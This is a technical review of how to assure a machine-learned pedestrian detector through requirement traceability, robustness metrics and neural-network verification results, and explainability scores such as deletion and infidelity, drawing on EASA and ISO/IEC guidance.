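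Requirements can still be linked to tests, but the links are less informative for a neural network than for conventional software. Conventional software should pass all its tests. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that nobody can expect this of a neural network, because the functions that need one don't have perfect solutions. A link from a requirement to the detector's test leads to a result of 4 misses in 10,000 encounters, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough.

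### Where else a trace could end

Borg, Englund and Durán suggested three alternatives in a short paper in the workshop volume *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017). A trace could end in a "safety cage" around the network, a human-interpretable model of the network, or the network's training and test examples.

A safety cage is a monitor that engineers can build from conventional code, so they can specify it and trace every line. In the car, it might apply the brakes when the radar reports an obstacle and the detector does not. EASA wants monitoring anyway, to check that the inputs stay within the operational design domain and the outputs and their confidence within specified limits. But the trace shows only that the monitor works as specified. A monitor that flags unusual images, for example, would not react if the detector missed a wheelchair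 user on a clear day.

An interpretable model could be a set of readable rules that imitates the network. A reviewer could link a requirement to a rule and see whether the rule makes sense. However, the car runs the network, and if the rules agree with it on 99% of images, all the network's dangerous misses could be in the remaining 1%.

Training examples are the easiest of these end points to set up because the developer already has them, but they only show what the network was trained on.

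Borg returned to the question in a contribution to the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019). He describes complete traceability from safety requirements to their implementation and tests as the central evidence in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe. He adds more candidates for what a requirement could be traced to, including the code that calls the machine-learning library, the architecture and the weights. He suspects that developers might need several of them because safety evidence tends to aim for exhaustiveness. For the pedestrian detector, a monitor and the training examples seem the most practical combination, because engineers can inspect both without interpreting weights.

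### Requirements on data

A direct link from a requirement to a training example may not explain why the example is in the data set. Aravantinos and Diehl describe a requirement to recognise obstacles in an urban context. Every image in the data set is urban, so every image gets the same link. To fix this, they propose a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers link each image to a part and each part to the requirement.

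If too many images belong to one part, the part is too broad to be informative, but if very few belong to each, the division is so fine that the team will never fill all the parts. The right level of detail is hard to know in advance, so Aravantinos and Diehl allow engineers to adjust the model after they have seen the data.

EASA suggests a similar count as one way to assess completeness. Developers divide the input space into cells according to its operating parameters and count the data points in each. With two parameters, the 100,000 training images might look like this:

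| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 70,000 | 29,000 |
| Wheelchair | 960 | 40 |

The team can now write requirements for the data, such as at least 500 images per cell, with boxes drawn to a stated accuracy. The fourth cell fails, and the team finds this out before training anything.

The table can still overstate the data's coverage. The 960 daytime images of wheelchair users could come from four videos of the same two people. A developer with good lineage records can count videos and people instead of images, which gives a better idea of how varied the training data is. EASA cautions that assessing completeness requires several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement.

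Test data need coverage as well, and EASA wants the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of operating parameters. For example, three light conditions, three types of weather, three speed bands and four types of pedestrian give 108 combinations but only 63 pairs of values, such as "night and wheelchair" or "fog and high speed". Twelve well-chosen test cases can include all 63 pairs, which is 100% pair coverage, but with one pedestrian per case the team would know almost nothing about the miss rate.

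SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper, and they printed the reviews in an appendix. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection seems right. A data requirement can show that the developer supplied 500 suitable images, but testing is needed to show whether the network learned from them. Data requirements are still useful because they fill the part of the gap that concerns the developer's inputs, which the developer can correct.

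### Tracing the decisions

The same reviewer was more positive about the paper's other proposal, tracing the engineers' decisions. Engineers arrive at an architecture largely by trying something, measuring the result and trying again. Often the only justification for a version is that it did better than the one before. Aravantinos and Diehl would therefore link every version to its predecessor and to the predecessor's score on a single agreed metric. Anyone could then check that each step was an improvement. If the team changes the metric, it has to check the whole chain again.

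They admit that a developer could cheat by delivering the final version and claiming to have got it right first time. They consider requiring developers to start from a catalogue of simple networks and make only small changes, such as adding one layer at a time, but acknowledge that this might be too restrictive because some networks only become good after several additions.

A complete, accurate record would also help in interpreting the failure rate. EASA warns that if developers change the data or the training after a poor test result, the test data may no longer be valid and they may need a new independent set. The record shows how many versions the team tried on the same 10,000 encounters. If the team tried 30 and kept the one with 4 misses, the upper bound calculated for a single test no longer holds.

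### Recording what happens in use

After release, traceability depends on recorded events. EASA puts its requirements for these records under explainability because they help explain the system's behaviour afterwards. In EASA's account, the operator uses the records to monitor whether people are using the system safely, the developer uses them to watch for unexpected behaviour and drifting inputs, and investigators use them to reconstruct accidents.

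Recording should start automatically no later than the AI-based system does and continue for as long as it operates. For monitoring, the data should be sufficient to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and follow long-term trends. Accident investigators also need to see how the system and its user interacted. For aircraft, EASA wants the data for accident investigation, but not necessarily the monitoring data, stored in crashworthy memory that retains it for a long time without power.

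*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists traceability among the requirements for digital AI systems that must be reformulated for machines that act physically, such as robots and self-driving cars. In one of its examples, a self-driving taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian across a street after its perception software misclassified the situation and its planning software began to pull over instead of keeping the car still. A record of the steering and braking commands alone would show an ordinary pull-over manoeuvre. To find the cause, an investigator needs to trace the command back to the perception output, and from there to the sensor data and the model version.

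A developer could make such records a condition of release. Suppose every emergency braking in the final road trials must leave a complete record, with the camera frames, the model version, the detector's output, the tracker's state and the brake command. If the trials produce 50 emergency brakings and 47 of the records are complete, completeness is 94%, and the developer has to fix the recorder and repeat the trials.

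This criterion counts only events that the system detected. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car doesn't brake and no event is counted. The records could be 100% complete yet omit the most important events. EASA's demand for recording throughout operation avoids part of the problem, though someone still has to find the miss in hours of data. Signals from outside the detector can help, such as sudden braking by the driver or a radar return with no matching detection.

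### Whether traced software has fewer defects

The case for traceability so far rests on plausible reasoning, but Mäder also summarises some empirical evidence for it in the volume by Antoniol and colleagues.

In a controlled experiment, 71 people did real programming tasks on two software projects that others had developed. They had trace links for half of the tasks. With links they were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions.

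Rempel and Mäder followed this with a study of 24 medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the existing links supported a given development activity, and compared this with the number of defects. They found that traceability had a significant effect on the defect rate. It is hard to tell from Mäder's summary how much a project would gain by going from, say, 80% to 100% coverage, because the summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

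The two studies complement each other. The experiment controlled who had links, but it measured short tasks. The open-source study covered defects in real projects, but it did not assign links at random. Careful teams may both record more links and make fewer mistakes, which could explain some of the difference.

*Traceability metrics as early predictors of software defects?* (Nassar and Scandariato, 2017) uses data from an automotive application to study requirements that several components implement, and components that implement several requirements. Nassar and Scandariato suspected that these relationships might be precursors of defects.

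These findings may apply only partly to a trained model. In the experiment, links probably helped because they led programmers to the right piece of code, but a network has no separate piece of code for wheelchair users that a link could point to. Nassar and Scandariato's second metric would also lose its value, because a single network implements nearly all the detection requirements and would always count as overloaded. The findings should apply better to the conventional software around the model, such as the tracker, the monitor and the programs that prepare the data. They are at most suggestive for links between requirements and training data.

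### Complete links that are wrong

Every indicator so far measures whether links exist. Rempel treats missing links as one of three kinds of problem, the others being links that are inappropriate for their purpose and links that are incorrect. He writes that projects rarely plan their traceability, that people often add links as an afterthought, and that their mistakes often go undetected.

The resulting gaps can be large, even under regulation. Rempel describes an analysis of the trace information that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical device approval. All the submissions attempted to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all had serious deficiencies, including missing and redundant links. The level of detail also varied so much that the reasons for individual links were very difficult to understand. Outside regulated industries, links may not exist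 at all. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) reports that links between requirements and tests were generally lacking at a large telecommunications company.

Automation helps with the workload. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, call manual linking cumbersome and error-prone, and study whether defects in the wording of requirements affect programs that recover links automatically. A human analyst usually corrects the program's suggestions as a safeguard. But Chitre, Hayes and colleagues, also writing in the volume by Antoniol and colleagues, recall an earlier experiment showing that researchers were wrong to expect analysts to improve the suggested links.

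For the pedestrian detector, suppose a reviewer opens the linked tests for all 18 covered requirements and finds that, for three of them, no linked test checks what the requirement specifies. One test with "wheelchair" in its name contains only pushchairs. Correct forward coverage is therefore 15 out of 20, or 75%, instead of 90%. Even a correct link doesn't show that the test is strong enough. A test with ten wheelchair users and a test with 1,000 both count as one link.

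Reading every link in a large project takes a lot of time, but auditors can estimate the share of wrong links from a random sample, much as testers estimate a miss rate. Someone who didn't create the sampled links reads the items at both ends of each one. If 60 links from a large set are all correct, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong links is about 5%.

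## The view that robustness should be proved or measured under disturbance

A detector can find a pedestrian in a test image and miss the same pedestrian after a change too small for a person to notice. Ordinary tests don't reveal this because they measure only whether the detector was right on each image, not how close it came to being wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause such an error. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the first part of a series on the robustness of neural networks, treats these errors as built-in malfunctions that developers can reduce only to a certain degree.

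On this view, engineers should judge a component by how well it performs when its inputs are disturbed. A failure rate measured on a proper random sample of encounters already includes disturbances in proportion to how often they occur. But an attacker with a sticker will look for an input that makes the component fail, however rare that input is. Fog, like wheelchair users, may also be too rare in the sample for a useful estimate.

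### Metrics for disturbed inputs

Let f be the model, x an input, y the correct output and δ a disturbance added to x. Engineers usually measure the size of the disturbance, ‖δ‖, in one of two ways. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single input value. In an image, a limit of 2/255 on this norm lets every colour value change by up to two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

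| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | Share of test inputs with f(x + δ) = y for every δ the attack tries, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| Certified accuracy | Share of test inputs with a proof that f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| Certified radius | Largest r with a proof that f(x + δ) = f(x) for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r |
| Performance drop | Accuracy on undisturbed inputs − accuracy on disturbed inputs |
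| Probability of violation | P(f(x + δ) ≠ y), with δ drawn at random from a stated distribution |

A typical attack calculates how each pixel affects the model's error, changes each pixel's value slightly to increase the error, and repeats this many times from different starting points.

Engineers want to know a model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it gets right under every allowed disturbance. Nobody can try every disturbance, so an attack gives only an upper limit, because a stronger attack might break some of the inputs that survived. A proof method gives a lower limit, because it may fail to prove that a robust input is robust.

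The gap between the limits can be wide enough to matter. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for two networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Both networks were trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255. A verification program had 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images.

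| | Narrower network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without disturbance | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Proved robust | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| No answer in time | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Possible robust accuracy | 66.04% to 72.62% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The last row adds the undecided images to the proved ones to get the upper limit. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one could still be more robust. Training for larger disturbances also reduced accuracy on undisturbed photographs. A network of the narrower design trained for changes of up to 8/255 got only 57.19% of them right.

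Performance drop is easier to measure. Suppose the pedestrian detector finds 980 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear images and 910 after a developer adds simulated fog to the same images. The drop is 7 percentage points. Because the images are paired, the developer can also see which results changed. If the detector lost 80 pedestrians and found 10 that it had missed before, fog changed 90 results, although the total fell by only 70.

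ISO/IEC (2025), a draft of a further part of the series, would count a system as robust in some respect if the drop stays below a threshold set in advance. This criterion is weak on its own, because a detector that finds 600 pedestrians in clear images and 590 in fog has a drop of only 1 point but is far worse in fog than the first one. Developers therefore also need a minimum accuracy under disturbance. The draft also requires testing each disturbance separately, where possible, and testing meaningful combinations, such as fog at dusk.

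To estimate the probability of violation, a tester could draw 10,000 random combinations of fog and blur for one image. If the detector finds the pedestrian every time, the 95% upper bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Estimating much smaller probabilities would take far more samples, unless the tester steers the sampling towards failure. In multilevel splitting, for example, the tester keeps the tenth of the samples that came closest to a miss, generates new samples around them, and repeats. If the first misses appear after six rounds, the probability is on the order of 10⁻⁶, and the tester has used thousands of samples instead of millions.

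### A certificate by randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certified radius without analysing the inside of the network. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the most frequent answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no disturbance with a Euclidean norm below

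R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the most frequent answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so

R = 0.125 × 4.652 ≈ 0.58

The formula works because a small disturbance only shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it still overlaps heavily with the original. In the worst case, a disturbance of size d lowers the probability of the leading answer from Φ(2.326) to Φ(2.326 − d/σ). The probability falls to one half, where the answer could change, when d is 2.326 × 0.25, or 0.58.

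A radius of 0.58 is small for a whole image. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1 and a disturbance of that size is spread evenly across them, each value changes by 0.0015, which is less than half of one of the 255 steps in that range. More noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius. Doubling σ to 0.5 would double it if the probabilities stayed the same, but if the noise makes the network less certain and the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.15, the radius falls to 0.52.

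The developer has to estimate p₁ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate is partly statistical. If the network gives the same answer for each of 1,000 copies, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, so the car would have to run the detector on many noisy copies of every frame. At 30 frames per second and 1,000 copies per frame, that is 30,000 runs per second.

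### Proofs or statistics

The second part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) argues for proofs. Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis. An engineer describes the network as a mathematical function and states a requirement, for example that the output stays the same for any rotation of the image up to 5 degrees. A program then returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

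The draft of part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC acknowledge that these methods are not sound, meaning they can miss a violation. Their advantage, according to the draft, is that they can explore the entire input space and produce counterexamples, while formal methods may be unable to check some properties. "Explore" overstates this, since any sample covers only a tiny part of the possible changes to 150,528 colour values. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it as under development in mid-2026.

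The disagreement is mostly about whether a failure's existence or its probability matters. Existence matters when there is an attacker, because a good attack may take a few seconds to find a failure that random sampling would hit once in a billion tries. With rain or sensor noise, nothing is searching for the worst case, so a detector that fails for one noise pattern in a billion could be acceptable, but requiring proof would rule it out.

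Proofs don't remove the need for sampling either. ISO/IEC point out in part 2 that a proof of local robustness covers only the surroundings of one test input. The certified accuracy of 66.04% in the table above is therefore a sample statistic. If the 10,000 photographs were a random sample from the conditions of use, the 95% lower confidence bound on certified accuracy in use would be about 65.3%.

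Global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, avoid this problem. ISO/IEC give aircraft collision avoidance as an example where engineers can state such properties, because each input has a meaning, such as a distance or a speed, and a known valid range. Nobody has a comparable description of all images that contain a pedestrian.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out which methods developers could use to meet its guidance. Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out, and their conclusions are not necessarily the agency's. They tried methods on a speech recogniser for air traffic control, a system for detecting damage on aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

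EASA's *MLEAP Final report* concludes that engineers can currently verify most robustness properties only locally, except where a model has few inputs. It compares three families of methods, one of which, empirical methods, includes field trials, benchmarks and expert judgement of outputs.

| | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trained model's output stay stable? | Suitable | Suitable | Limited confidence |
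| Does the model cope with corner cases? | Suitable | Together with statistics | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Can the system reach a dangerous state over time? | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Does the method scale? | Yes, by sampling | Yes, but locally | Needs people |

The consortium calls this an a priori assessment, so the entries are expert judgements, not experimental scores. One entry conflicts with the ISO/IEC draft. The consortium rejects statistics for the question about dangerous states because that question requires strong guarantees, but the draft allows statistics if the network has few enough outputs and the testers run enough sequences.

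The consortium recommends combining methods to cover as much of the input space as practical. For the pedestrian detector, a developer might sample fog and blur widely, then try to prove stability around the images where the detector came closest to missing a pedestrian. The consortium considered empirical methods alone an option only for low-criticality applications. It also found that most formal tools were still academic. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) had already concluded that such tools needed further development to handle models with many inputs.

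### How large a network verifiers can handle

The tools have improved since then. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

Most of the successful tools start from a range for each input and calculate a range for each neuron. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.5 and 0.7. The result lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Many networks then replace negative results with zero, which changes nothing here. But if b can be as high as 1.0, the range starts at −0.2, and the result may or may not be replaced with zero. The tool can approximate, which widens the ranges in later layers, or split the problem into two cases. With 30 such neurons there are up to about a billion combinations, so the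 tools need good ways to discard most of them early.

The number of parameters turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty:

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16, general image classification | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

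These results are from α,β-CROWN, which proved every property of VGG16, even though it is by far the largest of the three. Some of those properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel. A small disturbance probably leaves few neurons undecided, even in a very large network. The traffic sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1 and use functions that jump between two values, which the tools seem to handle badly. No tool proved any of their properties, but most of those properties have counterexamples and so could not be proved.

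A success rate of 94% doesn't mean that engineers can verify 94% of real networks, because the people who proposed the problems often simplified them. The competition's object detector, which is the network most similar to the pedestrian detector, is a version of YOLOv2 with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property is also modest, requiring only that at least one box still identify the object with enough confidence after any change to the pixels within a small bound.

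Verification tools can have bugs too. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such errors, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. For some problems the organisers know the right answer in advance, but for most they can check only the counterexamples. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

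A correct proof may not apply to the finished product, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while chips round their results. Developers often reduce the precision further to fit a network onto a small chip. The draft of part 3 calls for developers to check that the network still meets its robustness thresholds after such a change.

### Fog, stickers and camera movement

Critics object that the disturbances in these proofs are unlike real ones. If light fog changes each colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 0.1 on average, the Euclidean norm of the change is at least 39, about 67 times the radius of 0.58 in the smoothing example. The pedestrian is still easy to see, but the certificate doesn't apply. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, and that change can also fall outside the radius.

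Researchers have responded by describing disturbances with a few meaningful numbers instead of thousands of pixel changes. A developer could model fog as a blend of the image with white and let a verifier check every blend from 0 to 30%. The competition included several similar problems. In one, a generative model produces sheared versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier labels all of them correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 cases, 64 of them with proofs. In another, a generator produces pictures of a car at a given distance, and a second network has to estimate that distance. The tool proved 8 of 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Such proofs are closer to real conditions, but they cover only the pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include conditions such as wet snow on a windscreen.

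The allowed range of disturbance can also be tiny. In one set of problems, a camera moves through a room with disturbances such as a shift of 0.00001 metres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.00001 metres in less than a microsecond, so a proof over this range does not cover the change from one video frame to the next.

The evidence mostly suggests that a model that withstands one kind of disturbance will not necessarily withstand others. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial disturbances, including noise, simulated weather and adversarial examples, often carried over little or not at all to natural changes in the data. Those classifiers are now old, and larger models trained on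 more varied data may behave differently.

One of the traffic sign networks, for example, read 96.45% of German signs correctly but only 81.50% of Chinese signs from the categories that the two countries share. A second network read 95.28% of the German signs correctly and 83.90% of the Chinese ones. The difference is small, but a developer who chose by accuracy on German signs would have picked the network whose accuracy fell more when the country changed.

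Training on artificial disturbances also has limits. In an experiment in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the full MLEAP report, engineers added slightly rotated and shifted copies to a set of 60,000 clothing pictures. The error on unaltered test pictures was lowest with 40,000 copies and rose as more were added. The engineers attributed the rise to the training set no longer representing the test set.

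The pedestrian detector therefore needs a separate test and threshold for each disturbance the developer expects in the operational design domain. A certificate against small pixel changes could count towards the requirement on attacks or sensor noise, but the developer would still need foggy images, preferably including some taken in real fog, to set a limit on misses in fog.

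## The view that a component must be explainable before it can be trusted

A pedestrian detector can pass its tests in clear weather and in fog for the wrong reason. Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, and the network has learned to respond partly to the stripes. If the test images have the same pattern, the measured miss rate will be low. The detector may still miss people who cross elsewhere, and an engineer who could see that it relies on the stripes would expect those misses.

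Medical models have had similar faults. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on traces of which hospital a chest X-ray came from instead of signs of disease. It also cites a model that had learned that asthma patients have a lower risk of complications. This was true in the data because doctors treat these patients aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needs less care would have endangered asthma patients.

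On this view, nobody should rely on a component until the people responsible for it can find out why it gives its outputs. In the seminar report by Greenyer and colleagues, Borg suggests that for systems with learned components "Explainability first!" is a better slogan than "Safety first!", at least in the eyes of external safety assessors. ISO 26262 calls for source code reviews, but *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) points out that engineers can't directly apply this technique to hundreds of millions of weights. Assessors would therefore need explanations to provide some of the assurance they usually get from code reviews.

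### Three audiences

Developers and assessors want to know how the model behaves in general. Operators want to know whether to rely on it now, and investigators want to know why it failed in a particular case. EASA groups engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators under "development and post-ops" explainability, and puts end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers under "operational" explainability.

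EASA expects explanations for developers and assessors to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal any remaining bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviours. An explanation can concern the whole model, for instance by showing which images activate a part of the network most strongly. It can also concern a single output, as a saliency map does by marking the pixels that mattered most. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a classifier that reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The saliency map showed that the evidence for a cow came from the one black sheep. They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep, a gap that a developer could correct.

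An operator's need for explanation depends on how much the system decides. An improved traffic display doesn't change how pilots work, so EASA considers the existing rules for interface design sufficient. An assistant that suggests where to divert has to give reasons, because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. A person who can override a system that acts by itself needs enough information to know when to do so. A fully autonomous flight has no end user, but engineers and investigators still need explanations. Proposed Issue 03, on which EASA took comments until 12 August 2026, explores operations in which the user is remote or absent.

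Increasing trust is not always the right goal. EASA notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust. *What Clinicians Want* (2019), which includes a pilot study with 10 clinical stakeholders, defines explainability as a set of measurable attributes that clinicians can use to calibrate their trust in a model.

Investigators work from the records of a single event, but unlike a driver, they have time to test the model. They can run the same version of the model on the recorded frames, cover parts of the image and see when the detector finds the pedestrian.

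Legal requirements also distinguish between audiences. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, found two aims in the draft of the EU's AI Act. Explanations should enable users to interpret the output and use it properly, and should help verify that the system complies with the law. They conclude that a metric must be flexible enough for the different needs of the people who receive explanations. A single explainability score for the car would not show whether the driver or the assessor understood it.

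### EASA's five attributes

EASA writes that measuring explainability in practice requires first turning it into assessable attributes, and it proposes five for end users. The last column of the table adds invented checks for the car.

| Attribute | What EASA asks for | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The explanation is clear and unambiguous, and the user can comprehend it in the context of the task | Share of drivers who can correctly say what the message meant |
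| Relevance | The user can judge from it whether the decision was appropriate | Share of drivers who can tell justified braking from a false alarm |
| Level of abstraction | The amount of detail suits the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust | Drivers with and without experience both pass the checks above |
| Timeliness | The explanation comes when the user needs it | Share of messages that appear within 5 seconds after the car stops |
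| Validity | The explanation is valid | A faithfulness score, such as the deletion score below |

The attributes can conflict. A detailed explanation may give the user a better understanding, but it takes attention, which is scarce in an emergency. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when a situation is time-critical, so a car should probably brake first and explain afterwards. A system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage should inform the crew beforehand, because the action changes how the aircraft flies. Users can also learn in training how a system works and then interpret its actions themselves, which EASA calls latent explainability.

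EASA describes how a developer might satisfy the first four attributes, but gives no method for validity. This is a serious gap, because an explanation can be clear, well timed and seemingly relevant but still false. EASA also sets no numerical thresholds. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states only that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

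### Three checks on a prediction

EASA also counts monitoring inputs and outputs as part of explainability, and wants the system to indicate its confidence in each output. The EU project SAFEXPLAIN (October 2022 to September 2025), which worked on cars, trains and spacecraft, took a similar approach. CORDIS's progress report *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* describes three checks that help decide whether to trust a prediction.

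One check tests whether the input resembles the training data. If developers trained a system to identify only people, it should flag a scene containing a dog as unfamiliar. Another tests whether the model is reliable for this input, since a model can be unreliable even on inputs like those it was trained on. The remaining check tests whether the input holds enough information. When two people overlap, for example, the image may not show enough of the one behind.

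SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released a software library with tools that could support these checks. Some are variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their training data. They usually reconstruct unfamiliar data badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unlike the training data. The library can also run a model on several altered versions of an image that should all give the same result. If the pedestrian detector's confidence is 0.92 for the original, 0.90 for a mirrored copy and 0.41 for a slightly darker one, the original result deserves less trust.

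Separating the checks is useful because the remedies differ. Developers can collect more data for unfamiliar scenes and retrain a model that is unreliable in familiar ones. But if a parked van hides most of a pedestrian, more training may not help, and the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

None of the three checks shows why the detector reported a pedestrian. The detector that relies on zebra stripes could pass all of them whenever someone walks over a crossing in daylight. The checks are therefore more useful to an operator or an automatic monitor than to an assessor looking for shortcuts.

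### Deletion and insertion scores

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. One common score, the pointing game, measures something closer to plausibility. It counts how often the most important pixel on a saliency map lies inside a box that a human drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, in which case the score would penalise a map for correctly showing the road.

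They propose two scores that need no human judgement. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image in order of importance, starting with the most important, and records the model's confidence. If f(xₜ) is the confidence after the program has removed a fraction t of the pixels, the score is the area under the curve:

D = ∫ f(xₜ) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

A low score is better, since removing pixels that really matter should make the confidence drop quickly. Suppose the program removes the image of a pedestrian in equal thirds:

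| Share removed | None | One third | Two thirds | All | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of importance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| In random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

To calculate the area, an engineer averages the confidence at the start and end of each step, then averages the results. For the first order this gives (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.40. The random order is a useful baseline because 0.40 is hard to interpret without a comparison.

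For the insertion score, the program instead adds pixels in order of importance, and a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the image, because adding an oval region to a plain background could make the model classify it as a balloon. For deletion they replace pixels with a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts with the original image, so the model sees inputs closer to the one that needs explaining.

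An object detector produces bounding boxes as well as class probabilities. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) therefore measures how similar the model's output on a partly covered image is to the original detection.

Thresholds for these scores don't transfer between data sets. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), six common explanation methods had deletion scores of 0.12 to 0.39 on small images of handwritten digits, but 0.01 to 0.05 on larger photographs. A threshold of 0.1 would fail all six methods on the digits and pass all six on the photographs.

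### Infidelity, stability and sparsity

Deletion scores depend only on the order of the pixels. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also tests the importance values themselves. If φ is the list of importance values and I is a change that someone subtracts from the input x, then

infidelity = E[ (Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

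The term Iᵀφ is the drop in confidence that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. E stands for the average over a stated distribution of changes. Suppose an explanation gives a pedestrian's upper body an importance of 0.4 and the legs 0.3, and a tester covers them separately and together:

| Part covered | Predicted drop | Actual drop | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
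| Upper body | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Legs | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

If the three changes are equally likely, infidelity is about 0.0067. No pair of importance values could reduce it below 0.0044, because covering both parts lowers the confidence by more than the sum of the separate drops, and an explanation with a single number for each part can't represent the extra drop.

The infidelity score depends heavily on which changes are made to the input. Yeh and colleagues prove that several popular explanation methods each minimise infidelity, but for different distributions of changes, so a score reported without its distribution is incomplete. For images, they suggest removing square patches rather than single pixels, because the surrounding pixels reveal most of what a single missing pixel showed.

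An explanation should also stay roughly the same when the input barely changes. Yeh and colleagues measure this with max-sensitivity:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Suppose a slight change in brightness moves the importance values from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.1 and 0.6, while the detector's confidence stays at 0.9. The explanation changes by √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, and an investigator could draw opposite conclusions from two nearly identical frames. A related score divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, which makes results for different values of r easier to compare. Testers usually estimate max-sensitivity from random samples, so the true maximum may be higher.

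An explanation that is the same for every image is useless, yet it has a perfect max-sensitivity of zero. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both max-sensitivity and infidelity. They found that averaging an explanation over slightly altered copies of the input often improves both scores.

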